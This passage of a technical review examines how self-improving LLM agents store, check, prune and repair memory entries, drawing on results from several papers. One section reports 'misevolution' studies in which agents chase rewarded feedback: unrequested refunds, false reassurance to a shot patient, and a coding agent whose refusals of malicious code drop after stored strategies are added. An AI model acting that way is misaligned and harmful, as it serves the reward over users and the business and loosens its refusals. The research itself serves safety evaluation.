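On 684 tasks from WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the method raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from failures too, a difference of six tasks. Adding failures to two older methods designed for successful attempts raised the success rate of one by about a percentage point and lowered that of the other from 44.4% to 42.2%.

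The judge classified 72.7% of the shopping attempts correctly. This isn't a high figure. A judge that called every attempt a failure would have been right between 50% and 61% of the time, since the agent succeeded on 49.7% of these tasks with memory and 39.0% without it.

To find out how much the judge's errors matter, Ouyang and colleagues replaced it with simulated judges whose accuracy ranged from 50%, which is random guessing, to 100%. A judge with 90% accuracy used the true label 90% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. Success rates were similar for accuracies between 70% and 90%, and perfect labels gave the best result. They conclude that the method is robust to noise in the judge's labels.

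This seems to conflict with the driving results, where relying on a model's judgements made the memory worse than having none. The web agents were right about half the time, which kept the share of faulty entries moderate. Their memory also held written advice, which is harder to copy blindly than a finished path. And a wrong label may do limited damage to a lesson, since the model that writes the lesson works from the whole trajectory and may still draw something useful from it.

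The simulated errors are also less harmful than a real judge's. The simulation flipped labels at random, so a wrong lesson would often be stored alongside correct lessons from similar tasks. A real judge is more likely to make the same mistake on all the attempts that share a convincing error, and retrieval would then return several false lessons for the same query. The test used only 187 tasks, which gives each success rate a standard error of almost 4 percentage points, so it could have missed a moderate loss.

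Ouyang and colleagues also tried a check based on agreement among samples. The agent made five attempts at each shopping task, and a model compared them to find reasoning that held up across attempts, then wrote lessons. The success rate of a randomly chosen attempt rose from 49.7% to 53.0%, which is again a difference of about six tasks.

### Testing an update before accepting it

The checks so far judge an attempt, but a model can draw a bad lesson from an attempt that was judged correctly. Another approach is to try out the lesson. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mistake Notebook Learning*, accept an update to the memory only if it improves results on a batch of questions. Their method has three steps:

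1. The model answers a batch of questions, usually 16, with the current memory.
2. A tuner, which can be the same model or a stronger one, groups the questions by subject and studies the failures in each group. It writes a note for each subject with corrected examples, a correct approach, the cause of the mistake, a general strategy and a warning about when the note doesn't apply. The system merges the note with a similar one or adds it as a new entry.
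3. The model answers the same batch again with the revised memory. The system counts the answers that improved and subtracts those that got worse. If the result is above zero, it keeps the revision. Otherwise it restores the old memory.

If a revision fixes three answers and breaks one, the net change is +2 and the system keeps it. If it fixes two and breaks two, the system discards it, even though some of its notes may have been good.

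For mathematics and database questions, the system used the true answers to identify failures and score the revision. The largest gains were on KaggleDBQA, where a model turns questions into database queries. Accuracy rose from 19% to 28% with the small model Qwen3-8B, from 24% to 64% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and from 40% to 46% with Qwen3-Max. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, Qwen3-8B improved from 91.8% to 93.9%.

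The acceptance check accounts for little of these gains, which come from the whole method. Su and colleagues tested the parts separately with Qwen3-8B. The table gives accuracy in percent, measured per step for Mind2Web, a test of web navigation.

| Memory | GSM8K | KaggleDBQA | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 19.1 | 11.5 |
| Notes without grouping | 87.4 | 22.1 | 12.7 |
| Notes from grouped failures | 93.2 | 27.7 | 15.2 |
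| Grouped failures and the acceptance check | 94.1 | 28.4 | 15.6 |

Grouping the failures added between 2.5 and 5.8 points. The check added only 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 points, and the gain on KaggleDBQA was about one question out of 185. The check also made the notes in the prompt much shorter. On Mind2Web, their average length fell from 1,710 tokens to 556.

The check may matter more when there is little to learn. On AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ended with an empty notebook, presumably because no revision passed, and scored 73.2%, the same as without a memory. Two other methods stored entries and scored 64.2% and 44.6%. There were only 56 test tasks, but the model completed 16 fewer of them with the second method than without a memory.

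The procedure tests each revision on the same questions that produced it. The notes contain corrected examples from that batch, so the model may answer a question correctly the second time because the answer is in its prompt. Passing the check is then weak evidence that the revision will help with new questions. When Su and colleagues went through the KaggleDBQA training questions a second time, accuracy on those questions rose to 62.1%, while accuracy on the test questions fell from 28.1% to 23.2%. This is consistent with the concern, and they recommend going through the training set only once. Testing each revision on fresh questions would address the problem more directly, but would require more questions.

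A small batch also lets through useless revisions by luck. As an invented example, suppose a revision has no effect on average but gives each of 16 answers a 5% chance of improving and a 5% chance of getting worse. The batch's score would still rise about a third of the time. Su and colleagues argue that larger groups of related failures give a more reliable signal because random effects average out. On KaggleDBQA, accuracy was 24% with a batch of one and 28% with a batch of 16, and the larger batch left a third as many entries. Batch size mattered much less in *M2Note* (2026), which extends the method to models that read images. Accuracy on a visual mathematics test stayed between about 76% and 77.4% for batches of 1 to 32.

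On web and app tasks, the system had no correct answers to check against, so the tuner judged both the original attempts and the new ones. If the tuner favours a certain kind of wrong attempt, notes that encourage such attempts will appear to improve the results. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their rule cannot remove the tuner's systematic errors in judging.

### Screening by a stronger model

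A stronger model can also inspect each new heuristic. Wang and colleagues tested this on WebShop with Qwen3-Coder-Next as the agent. GPT-5.5 assessed every new skill, and only the skills it approved entered the memory. The agent's final success rate was 46.0%, compared with 38.7% when it stored skills without screening.

They then added the approved skills as a permanent, unchanging layer to the memory of an agent that otherwise kept no heuristics. This agent stored trajectories and outcomes, wrote guidance for each task when needed, and discarded it afterwards. Adding the skills lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

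So the same screening improved one memory, but its output harmed another. GPT-5.5 judged the skills one at a time, and a skill that is sound by itself may suit the task less well than guidance written for it, contradict that guidance, or distract the agent from it. Wang and colleagues don't establish which of these explanations is right. They also report only overall success rates, without the variation between runs, although the 12-point fall is large compared with the 1-to-4-point spread in most of their other WebShop results.

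The comparison shows that even a true and generally useful skill can lower performance if the agent already has something better, so a check should measure how the agent performs with and without the heuristic. The test used by Su and colleagues does this by running the same questions with the old memory and the new one.

### Heuristics that succeed and do harm

Every evaluator above is meant to measure success at the task, but a heuristic can score well on that measure and still harm the user or the business that runs the agent. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call the wider problem "misevolution", in which an agent's efforts to improve itself change its behaviour in unintended and sometimes harmful ways.

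In one example, a customer-service agent remembers that customers gave high ratings after refunds, and then offers refunds to people who haven't asked for them. In another, a medical agent has a record of good feedback for reassuring patients. When a user reports having been shot, it reassures them and suggests deep breathing. Both records are accurate, because the earlier actions did receive good feedback, but the agents mistakenly treat that feedback as the goal.

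Shao and colleagues wrote 40 such cases by hand, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained records of past actions with their feedback, followed by a new request. They placed these records in the prompts of seven models. A language model and a person judged the responses. Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of users or other affected parties in more than 60% of cases. Without the records, no model did so in any case.

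The contrast is strong evidence that the memory caused the behaviour. The researchers designed each history to make a harmful shortcut look successful, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice. They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, in which an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B built its own memory. Its behaviour on ten test requests stayed stable until round 60 and then became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This was a single run with a small test, but it suggests that one rewarded mistake can be enough to make an agent less safe.

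Harm can also come from heuristics that have nothing to do with the harmful task. In another experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and wrote down strategies. Shao and colleagues then asked it for malicious code, with and without those strategies in the prompt. It refused 99.4% of requests without them and 54.4% with them. It produced working harmful code for 0.6% of requests without them and 20.6% with them. Part of this effect may come from putting any long technical text in the prompt. Either way, an evaluator that checks whether each bug was fixed would have no basis for rejecting the strategies.

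A more accurate success label doesn't solve this problem. An evaluator that measures customer ratings perfectly will still accept the refund heuristic, because refunds do raise ratings. To reject the heuristic, it would need a second criterion, such as whether the action follows the company's refund policy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has since included memory misevolution in its tests of AI risks. It describes the same process, in which agents store highly rated trajectories and later retrieve them for similar requests.

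Shao and colleagues also tried intervening when the memories were used, by telling the models to treat them as reference only and make their own decisions based on the current situation. The average rate of unsafe responses in the hand-written cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. For the coding agent, the refusal rate recovered only to 66.9%.

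## How does pruning choose what to delete, and does it work?

Pruning deletes entries after they have been stored, so unlike a check before storage, it can use what happened when the agent read them. It works fairly well when the system learns the true outcome of each task. In the most detailed study, deleting records that often preceded failures raised accuracy by about four points on two of three tasks. When a language model judged the outcomes instead, the same rule lowered accuracy on two of the three.

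Suzgun and colleagues recommend pruning to keep faulty heuristics from spreading in Dynamic Cheatsheet, but they let the curator decide what to drop whenever it rewrites the memory. Neither the 2025 paper nor the 2026 version compares a curator that can delete entries with one that can't, so their results don't show what pruning contributes. The count beside each entry is an unreliable basis for deletion because the curator writes it without knowing which answers were right.

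Pruning is older than language models. The 1995 paper *Remembering to Forget* deals with case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. It describes the "utility problem", where searching for stored knowledge slows the program more than the knowledge helps it. A common remedy was to delete whatever didn't improve performance. A useless case mainly wasted search time in those systems, but in a language model's memory it can also lead to wrong answers, because the model may follow it.

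### Three deletion rules

Xiong and colleagues tested two deletion rules, separately and combined, on their three agents, which answer questions about health records, plan a car's path and identify network attacks. Let fᵢ(t) be the number of times the agent has retrieved record i by query t.

The rare-use rule looks back over a fixed period, from query t′ to query t. It deletes record i if

fᵢ(t) − fᵢ(t′) ≤ α.

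For health records, the period was 200 queries and α was 0, so the rule deleted any record the agent hadn't retrieved in that time. For the other two agents, the period was 300 queries and α was 1.

The poor-results rule looks at the tasks for which the agent retrieved the record. Let Φₘ be the evaluator's score for the m-th of these tasks, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Once the agent has retrieved the record often enough, the rule deletes it if

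(Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_f) / f ≤ β, where f = fᵢ(t).

The researchers required about five retrievals for all three agents. They set β to 0.5 for network attacks. For health records, they set it to 0.7 with the true answers and 0.3 with a model's judgement. The driving version instead deleted a record if the paths planned with it were, on average, a distance of more than 5.0 from the true path. A path had to be within 2.5 to count as a success, so a record could be followed by a failure every time and still not be deleted.

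For the combination, the paper gives the formula φ_combine = φ_period × φ_history, where each φ is 1 if its rule would delete the record and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, this deletes only records that meet both tests, so it should delete fewer records than either rule alone. But the health-records memory ended with 302 records under the rare-use rule, 784 under the poor-results rule and only 248 under the combination. The paper's introduction also describes the two tests as removing different kinds of record. The experiments therefore almost certainly deleted a record that met either test, which corresponds to

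1 − (1 − φ_period)(1 − φ_history).

The rare-use formula seems incomplete too. The driving agent retrieves one record per query, so 300 queries produce 300 retrievals. If every surviving record needs at least two retrievals, no more than 150 records can survive a check. The last check in a run of 2,000 queries comes at query 1,800, and the agent can add at most 200 records after that, so the run should end with no more than 350. One run ended with 467 records. Either the program kept records that were too new to have had a fair chance of being retrieved, or it used a looser threshold than the paper gives.

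### Results for the three rules

The table gives the success rate in percent, with the final number of records in brackets. In each half of the table, the same evaluator decided what to store and scored the results used to decide what to delete.

| Evaluator and rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, no deletion | 38.89 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |
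| True answer, rare use | 39.04 (302) | 50.94 (467) | 61.83 (148) |
| True answer, poor results | 42.65 (784) | 51.81 (846) | 67.67 (755) |
| True answer, combination | 42.88 (248) | 49.81 (323) | 63.50 (82) |
| Model, no deletion | 31.35 (1,881) | 37.04 (1,161) | 60.67 (1,083) |
| Model, rare use | 30.30 (379) | 36.39 (426) | 59.58 (163) |
| Model, poor results | 32.04 (1,818) | 34.02 (1,019) | 53.08 (1,115) |
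| Model, combination | 29.52 (377) | 35.63 (372) | 53.83 (160) |

The rare-use rule removed most of the memory and changed the success rate by 1.5 points or less. We would expect this if the queries stay much the same over a run, because a record that the agent hasn't retrieved for 200 queries is unlikely to affect the next 200. The rule does little against error propagation, because faulty records do the most damage when the agent retrieves them often, and the rule doesn't delete those records.

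With the true answers, the poor-results rule gave 90 more correct answers on health records and 52 more on network attacks. Both gains are more than twice their standard errors if we treat the runs as independent samples. On the driving task, the gain of 17 successes out of 2,000 could easily be chance. The combination kept the whole gain on health records with a quarter of the records. It kept almost none of the gain on network attacks, but its 82 records did as well as the 860 stored without deletion.

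Deletion mattered much less than the choice of what to store. Averaged over the three agents, switching from storing everything to storing only correct attempts raised the success rate by 16 points, and the poor-results rule added another 3 points.

When the true answers are used to filter records, few wrong ones enter the memory, so the pruning rule must mostly have deleted records that had solved their own task. In the health records test, the agent answered about 1,020 questions correctly, which brought the total stored to roughly 1,120 with the 100 starting records. About 340 of these had been deleted by the end. A correct record can still mislead, as the earlier example of code that counts prescriptions shows. Xiong and colleagues emphasise this point in the published version and describe the results of later tasks as "free quality labels" for stored records, though the labels are free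 only if the system would have learned those results anyway.

To explain the gain, Xiong and colleagues split tasks by whether the rule later deleted their closest-matching record. The task's input was about equally similar to the record's input in both groups, but the agent's output was much less similar to the record's output when the record was later deleted. They conclude that the rule removes records the agent can't use. But the comparison is partly circular. The rule deletes a record because tasks that used it failed, and a failed attempt will often look unlike a correct solution to a similar question. Low output similarity may therefore result from the failures rather than cause them.

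### Deletion by an unreliable judge

The largest loss in the table was on network attacks, where deletion based on the model's judgements lowered the success rate from 60.67% to 53.08%, or 91 fewer correct answers. The memory also ended up slightly larger than without deletion. The judge must have accepted at least 1,015 of the 1,200 new attempts, compared with 983 without deletion, even though fewer were correct. This suggests that the rule tended to keep records that led to answers the judge accepted.

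The evaluator from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of right attempts and 40% of wrong ones, shows how this can happen. Take a good entry with which the agent succeeds 70% of the time, and a bad one with which it succeeds 30% of the time. The judge will report success rates of

- 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75% for the good entry, and
- 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55% for the bad one.

A rule that deletes entries with at most 50% success would probably keep both. Raising the threshold to 65% would separate them again, but the gap between their recorded success rates has shrunk from 40 points to 20, so the system needs about four times as many retrievals to tell them apart with the same confidence. This example assumes that the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge reliably accepts the error that the bad entry causes, the entry will have a high recorded success rate no matter how many times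 it is retrieved.

Xiong and colleagues suggest training the evaluator on the task at hand to reduce its errors. On health records, they used a lower threshold with the weaker evaluator, which is almost the opposite of what the example recommends. Compared with no deletion, the rule then shrank the memory by only 3% and raised accuracy by only 0.7 points.

### Shifting tasks and a fixed limit

A record that was once useful may not suit later queries. To simulate this, Xiong and colleagues sorted the health-records and driving queries into three groups by their embeddings and presented one group after another. The agents did about as well as they had with the queries in their original order. On health records, the combination did better than the poor-results rule alone, and the researchers suggest that deleting unused records helps keep performance stable when tasks change.

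This is plausibly because the poor-results rule averages a record's results over its whole life, so it reacts slowly. Suppose a record has 16 successes in 20 retrievals when the tasks change, and every later retrieval ends in failure. With a threshold of 50%, the rule will delete the record only after 12 failures. The rare-use rule, by contrast, can remove a record as soon as the new queries stop retrieving it.

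However, the experiment was an easy test because none of the three groups ever came back, so records the agent no longer needed were safe to delete. In a job with seasonal work, such as preparing tax returns, the same rule would delete the relevant records every summer. The results also appear only as curves, without numbers for the differences.

In another test, the researchers capped the health-records memory at its starting size of 100 records. After each task, the system applied the rare-use rule and, if the memory was still too large, removed the record with the lowest average result. The agent still did much better than with its original 100 records. The researchers also tried several caps for the driving agent. With the true paths as feedback, its performance levelled off as the cap rose.

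*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) also found that limiting memory need not lower the success rate. Agents with a memory solved 47 to 49 out of 50 new tasks of a familiar kind, compared with 39 for agents without one. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for one deletion policy to beat another. The selective policy beat simple cache rules, such as deleting the least recently used entry, only when the stream of tasks contained noise, since it hardly matters which entries the system deletes if most of them are sound.

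### How long to wait before deleting

An entry's first few results are a poor guide to its quality, but every retrieval of a bad entry can mislead another query. Suppose again that the agent succeeds 70% of the time with a good entry and 30% with a bad one, and that the system deletes an entry if at most half of its retrievals succeeded. After three retrievals, the chance that the good entry has at most one success is

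0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.216,

so the system wrongly deletes it 22% of the time. The bad entry survives equally often, by succeeding at least twice.

To compare the losses, we reuse the numbers from the illustrative model of growth, in which each entry is relevant to 36 queries and the model answers 60% of them correctly without it. We then lose 0.3 correct answers on average each time the system retrieves a bad entry, and 0.1 for each query that arrives after the system has deleted a good one. The last two columns of the table show the total loss for one bad entry and one good entry, and for one bad entry and ten good entries.

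| Retrievals before the check | Good entry deleted | Bad entry survives | Answers lost, one good entry | Answers lost, ten good entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 22% | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 16% | 16% | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 15% | 5% | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 5% | 2% | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| No deletion | 0% | 100% | 10.8 | 10.8 |

When half of the entries are bad, checking each entry after five retrievals works best, but three or ten would be almost as good. When only one in eleven is bad, a longer wait is better, and deleting after three retrievals barely improves on never deleting. Most of the loss then comes from deleting good entries. Pruning should therefore wait longer when a strict check before storage keeps more bad entries out.

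The figures in the table are for a single check. If the rule checks again after every retrieval, a good entry has more chances to be deleted because of a run of poor results. With a minimum of five retrievals, the chance that the rule eventually deletes the good entry rises from 16% to 33%, and with a minimum of ten it rises from 15% to 20%. However, repeated checks also eventually remove nearly every bad entry that the agent keeps retrieving.

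The calculation also leaves out what happens to the wrong answers. If the system stores them, then the longer it waits to delete a bad entry, the more bad entries that one can produce, which is a reason to check earlier.

### Which entry deserves the credit?

So far each success or failure has belonged to one entry. The health-records agent reads four records before each question, and a failure lowers the average of all four. Suppose the agent succeeds 30% of the time when a certain bad record is in the prompt and 70% otherwise. If a good record appears beside the bad one in 60% of its retrievals, its own success rate will be

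0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46%,

and a 50% threshold will probably delete it. If two records always appear together, their results are identical and no counting rule can separate them. This is likely with near-duplicates, since a similarity search tends to return all the copies. One AlfWorld memory that Zhang, Lin and colleagues examined contained two entries that were identical to the last character.

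Pruning by success rate can also keep or delete the wrong entries when problems differ in difficulty. A 50% threshold would delete an entry that raises success on hard problems from 20% to 45% and keep one that lowers success on easy problems from 95% to 80%. The health-records agent kept a record only if it succeeded more than 70% of the time with that record, although it answered only 43% of all questions correctly. Some of the deleted records may have missed the threshold because they were used on harder questions.

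A fairer measure is the success rate with an entry minus the success rate without it. The system could estimate this by withholding the entry from a random half of the queries that match it. But the estimate needs a lot of data. For the difference to be twice its standard error, an entry that lowers success from 60% to 30% needs about 20 queries with it and 20 without. One that raises success from 60% to 70% needs about 180 of each. Few entries in the experiments above were relevant to that many queries.

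The WebShop experiment by Zhang, Lin and colleagues used this kind of comparison and found that deleting one page-turning procedure helped both agents. All eight procedures were in the prompt for every shopping task, so they had identical records of use and success, and neither the rare-use rule nor the poor-results rule could have identified the harmful one. Without that procedure, GPT-5.4-mini bought something in 21 of the 50 sessions instead of 14, and ran 142 searches instead of 81. GPT-5-mini ran out of steps in 17 sessions instead of 22.

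The researchers removed only this one procedure. Testing all eight the same way would take 450 sessions for each agent, including the 50 with the full memory, and one run of 50 sessions per procedure would still miss small effects. The model that maintained the memory didn't remove the procedure on its own, and the wording was unchanged after two more passes through the training data. By then the memory had grown to 16 procedures, and the eight new ones mostly repeated earlier advice for particular types of product.

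Outcome scores also become unreliable if an entry's text changes. For example, about 80 of the 99 votes for ExpeL's top rule were for earlier versions. A system that edits its entries would have to restart the count after each substantial change and wait for new results before it could judge the entry again.

### Learning an entry's value

Instead of deleting an entry after a fixed test, a system can keep a running estimate of its value and use the estimate to decide what to retrieve. A common way to update such an estimate is

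V ← V + η(r − V),

where r is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, and η controls how quickly old results fade. With η = 0.2, an entry that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.64 after one failure, 0.51 after two and 0.41 after three. It drops below a threshold of 0.5 after three failures, whereas the lifetime average in the earlier example took 12. The cost is more noise. With this η, the estimate is about as uncertain as an ordinary average over nine retrievals, however long the entry has been in use.

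Lowering an entry's rank is easier to undo than deleting it, but only if the system sometimes retrieves low-scoring entries. Otherwise, an entry that scores low early on by chance can never recover. Because the score measures how often the agent succeeds when the entry is present, it is still a correlation and has the same problems with shared credit and difficulty.

Wang and colleagues use a more careful estimate, although they apply it to a choice between four ways of using past experience and not to single entries. For each option, their system averages the results from similar past tasks:

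r̂ = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The weight wᵢ is the similarity between the past task and the new one, reduced if the result is old. The reward rᵢ is the outcome of the task minus a small penalty for any extra model calls. If an option succeeded on a task with similarity 0.9 and failed on an equally recent one with similarity 0.3, its estimated value is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 (ignoring the penalty), while a plain average would give 0.5. An option can therefore have a high value for one kind of task and a low value for another. The system adds a bonus to options it has rarely tried on similar tasks, so that early bad luck doesn't rule them out.

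Values for single entries would be much harder to estimate this way, because each entry has so few results. In the health-records runs, four records were retrieved for each of 2,392 questions, making 9,568 retrievals. With about 1,000 records, that averages fewer than ten retrievals per record, even before dividing them by type of question. If there were only four options to choose from, the same number of questions would give about 600 results for each.

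### Deleting compared with rewriting

A language model can also choose what to delete by reading the entries. The evidence comes from the ablation by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from correct solutions to grid puzzles. In every condition, the researchers gave it the same puzzles in the same order, one at a time, and changed only what it could see and do during an update. The table gives accuracy on 50 new puzzles after 400 updates.

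| What GPT-5.4 could do in an update | Old entries visible | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite entries | Yes | 43.2% |
| Only add entries | Yes | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | Yes | 64.0% |
| Only add entries | No | 70.0% |
| Nothing (prompt contains the original solved examples) | – | 76.6% |

Allowing deletion but not editing scored 14 points higher than allowing neither, and about 21 points higher than the usual procedure of rewriting. Unlike rewriting, deletion cannot introduce a new mistake, and the remaining entries keep their original wording, including any conditions on their use.

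The size of the benefit is uncertain. Most of these scores seem to come from single runs, and on a 50-puzzle test, 14 points is a difference of seven puzzles. The researchers ran the comparison in four settings, with one or eight puzzles per update and with updates either compulsory or optional. After 400 puzzles, the version with deletion was ahead in all four, by 4 to 14 points. Across all twelve comparisons, including the earlier tests after 100 and 200 puzzles, it was ahead in eight, level in two and behind in two. These results favour deletion, but the average benefit could as easily be five points as ten.

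Forbidding rewriting raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and hiding the old entries raised it by another 20, so the scores in the table don't support the paper's claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. When GPT-5.4 could see its earlier lessons, it apparently carried their mistakes into new ones. With eight puzzles per update, however, hiding the old entries gave slightly or much lower scores. The researchers suggest that seeing the old entries helps the model decide where new material belongs, and that the harm builds up only over many small updates.

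Hiding the old entries is not a practical alternative to pruning, because a model without access to what it has already written keeps repeating it. With eight puzzles per update, the memory collected almost five times as many entries as when the old ones were visible, and eventually became too long for the prompt.

GPT-5.4 also had unusually good material, since every lesson came from a correct solution. The four coding agents described earlier could delete entries, and their performance still fell from its peak. But they could also rewrite entries, so the decline doesn't show that deletion failed.

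### AutoRefine

The AutoRefine system scores, prunes and refines its stored lessons. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested their own adaptation of it as a baseline, along with agents that had no memory, a simpler store of lessons, or a store of raw trajectories. Each agent practiced for ten rounds and then attempted new tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three models.

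| Test | No memory | AutoRefine | Plainer store of lessons | Raw trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 57.5 | 69.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| WebShop | 37.5 | 42.0 | 40.3 | 48.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 26.9 | 28.8 | 33.2 | 38.5 |

AutoRefine scored higher than no memory in eight of the nine combinations of model and test. Its largest gain was 15 points, with Gemma-4-31B on AlfWorld, and its one loss was less than a point. But it scored below raw trajectories in eight combinations and tied with them in the ninth, and it beat the plainer store of lessons in only two.

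Scoring and pruning didn't give AutoRefine an advantage here, but the comparison can't show whether they helped, because AutoRefine also writes its lessons differently from the plainer store and the test didn't include a version with pruning switched off. Wang and colleagues were comparing AutoRefine with their own method, and adapting it for the test may have weakened it. Some results also varied considerably between runs. AutoRefine's three runs with Qwen3-Coder-Next on AlfWorld had a standard deviation of 6.7 points.

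Wang and colleagues see a more basic limit to this kind of maintenance, because deleting a rule does not remove the lessons the system has already derived from it.

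## Can an error outlive the heuristic that caused it?

Deleting a faulty heuristic may leave the attempts it influenced in memory, and a curator that draws lessons from them can write the same mistake down again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction, to distinguish it from error propagation, in which retrieving a stored error leads to mistakes on other tasks. The mechanism is plausible, but the only direct evidence for it is one correlation with serious weaknesses. The evidence is better for their remedy, which is to keep a record of each attempt but store no general lessons.

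### A family tree of entries

Take the agent that counts prescriptions instead of patients, and suppose that it now stores heuristics as well as trajectories. (The entries are invented.)

| Entry | Origin | Content | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic A | An early attempt | To count patients on a drug, count the rows in the prescriptions table | No |
| Trajectory 1 | Attempt with A in the prompt | Counts rows for a question about aspirin | No |
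| Trajectory 2 | Attempt with A in the prompt | Converts the dates to one format, then counts rows for insulin | No |
| Heuristic B | Drawn from trajectories 1 and 2 | To count patients with any kind of record, count the rows in its table | No |
| Heuristic C | Drawn from trajectory 2 | Convert dates to one format before comparing them | Yes |
| Trajectory 3 | Attempt with B in the prompt | Counts rows for a question about blood tests | No |
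| Heuristic D | Drawn from trajectory 3 | To count patients who had a test, count the test results | No |

If the system deletes only A, the other six entries remain. B is broader than A, so the mistake now affects questions about blood tests, which A didn't cover. If the system deletes B and D as well, the three trajectories still contain the faulty code, and the curator may draw a similar rule from them. Deleting every heuristic derived from A would also remove C, which is good advice.

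The system can clean up fully only if it has recorded which heuristics were in the prompt during each attempt and which attempts each new heuristic came from. It can then follow the links from A to B, C and D, and either delete these heuristics or derive them again from sound attempts. It must also remove the faulty trajectories or keep the curator from learning from them.

### The chance of storing a reproduced error

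Wang and colleagues break the process into three probabilities. They can't observe directly whether a heuristic is faulty, so they flag it if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on test tasks that retrieved it than on the others. For one occasion on which the curator writes a new heuristic:

- q is the chance of exposure, meaning that the curator reads at least one attempt made with a flagged heuristic in the prompt;
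- α is the chance that the new heuristic is itself flagged, given exposure;
- η is the chance that the system stores the new heuristic, given that it is both exposed and flagged.

The chance of storing an exposed, flagged heuristic is then qαη. With the invented values q = 0.4, α = 0.5 and η = 0.6, it is 0.12. This excludes flagged heuristics that the curator writes without exposure.

Pruning a flagged heuristic lowers q only gradually, because attempts made before the deletion still count as exposed. Skipping all exposed attempts brings q to zero at once, but requires the records described above. A curator that recognises mistakes better lowers α, and a check before storage lowers η. That check can't use the flag, because the flag depends on how tasks turn out after the system has stored and retrieved the heuristic.

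Wang and colleagues stress that α is neither a causal effect nor a growth rate. If the curator writes a flagged heuristic half the time regardless of what it reads, α is 0.5 even though exposure makes no difference. To find the causal effect, we would have to compare the same curator on the same tasks with and without exposure.

Growth also depends on how often the curator reads exposed attempts. With α = 0.5 and η = 0.6, a flagged heuristic leaves an average of three stored, flagged descendants if it affects writing on ten later occasions, but only 0.3 if it affects writing on one.

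### An audit of parents and descendants

Wang and colleagues looked for reproduction in logs from six combinations of model and test. In most of the six, stored heuristics with at least one flagged parent were flagged more often than those with none. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, with Llama-4-Scout on AlfWorld.

The gap is large, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many heuristics were in each group, so it could come from a handful of cases. They also write that they haven't recomputed the totals or checked them against the detailed logs.

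The comparison doesn't control for task difficulty either, which can distort these flags just as it distorts pruning by success rate. A heuristic and its descendants usually concern similar tasks, so difficulty alone could produce a gap even if the descendants inherited no error.

The flags are also noisy, because a heuristic can be flagged after only three retrievals. If the agent succeeds half the time whether or not it uses a heuristic, it has a 50% chance of succeeding at most once in three tries, which is enough to flag that heuristic. The agent may also retrieve a parent and its descendant in the same few tasks, so the same unlucky failures could flag both.

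In a better test, an agent would attempt the same tasks with and without a planted faulty rule, and a curator would then draw lessons from each set of attempts. The AppWorld experiment with correct and incorrect rules included only the first of these steps.

### Tracing and repairing descendants

Several groups have built systems that clean up after an error, although mostly for stored facts and procedures that depend on them. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that acts when someone deletes or corrects an entry. The system withdraws everything derived from that entry, rebuilds what it can from sources that are still valid, and returns a rebuilt entry to use only if it passes a set of checks.

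In tests, six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries in use. The new system left none, but its design ensures this as long as its records of which entry influenced which are complete. Much of the material it withdrew also never returned to use. In a test based on tool use, the system restored 22.4% of the candidates for repair after a deletion and 45.1% after a correction.

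Even small gaps in the records can leave many affected entries in use. When Zhao, Dai and colleagues removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in use, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. We would expect roughly these figures if finding each entry required about 19 links to be intact, since 1 − 0.99¹⁹ is 17% and 1 − 0.95¹⁹ is 62%.

Not every descendant needs repair, as heuristic C illustrates. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this with an assistant that stored facts about a supply chain and drew yes-or-no conclusions from them. Some of the facts were wrong, and the researchers later corrected them. Leaving an outdated conclusion in memory after the correction lowered accuracy on related questions from 99.6% to 90.7%. But with one of the two models they tested, only 682 of 2,630 conclusions downstream of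 a correction were wrong. For example, a conclusion that holds if either of two facts is true can still be correct after one of them turns out to be false.

Chae and colleagues then had a language model record only the entries that supported each conclusion. Following these records reached at least 95% of the wrong descendants at every chain length, though it reached only about half of all descendants in the longest chains of reasoning. Randomly chosen records of the same size reached about two-thirds of the wrong descendants. The selective records reduced the number of conclusions the system had to rederive by 44%, but they took about 100,000 tokens per run to make and saved only about 2,500.

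Repairing the current answer doesn't always repair the memory. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 150 cases in which a faulty record had led an agent to a wrong answer, and identified the faulty record for each repair method. When all the memories the agent had retrieved were deleted and it answered again, it was correct in 34.0% of cases. Their own method, which traces the consequences of the fault and redoes the affected steps, succeeded in 85.3%.

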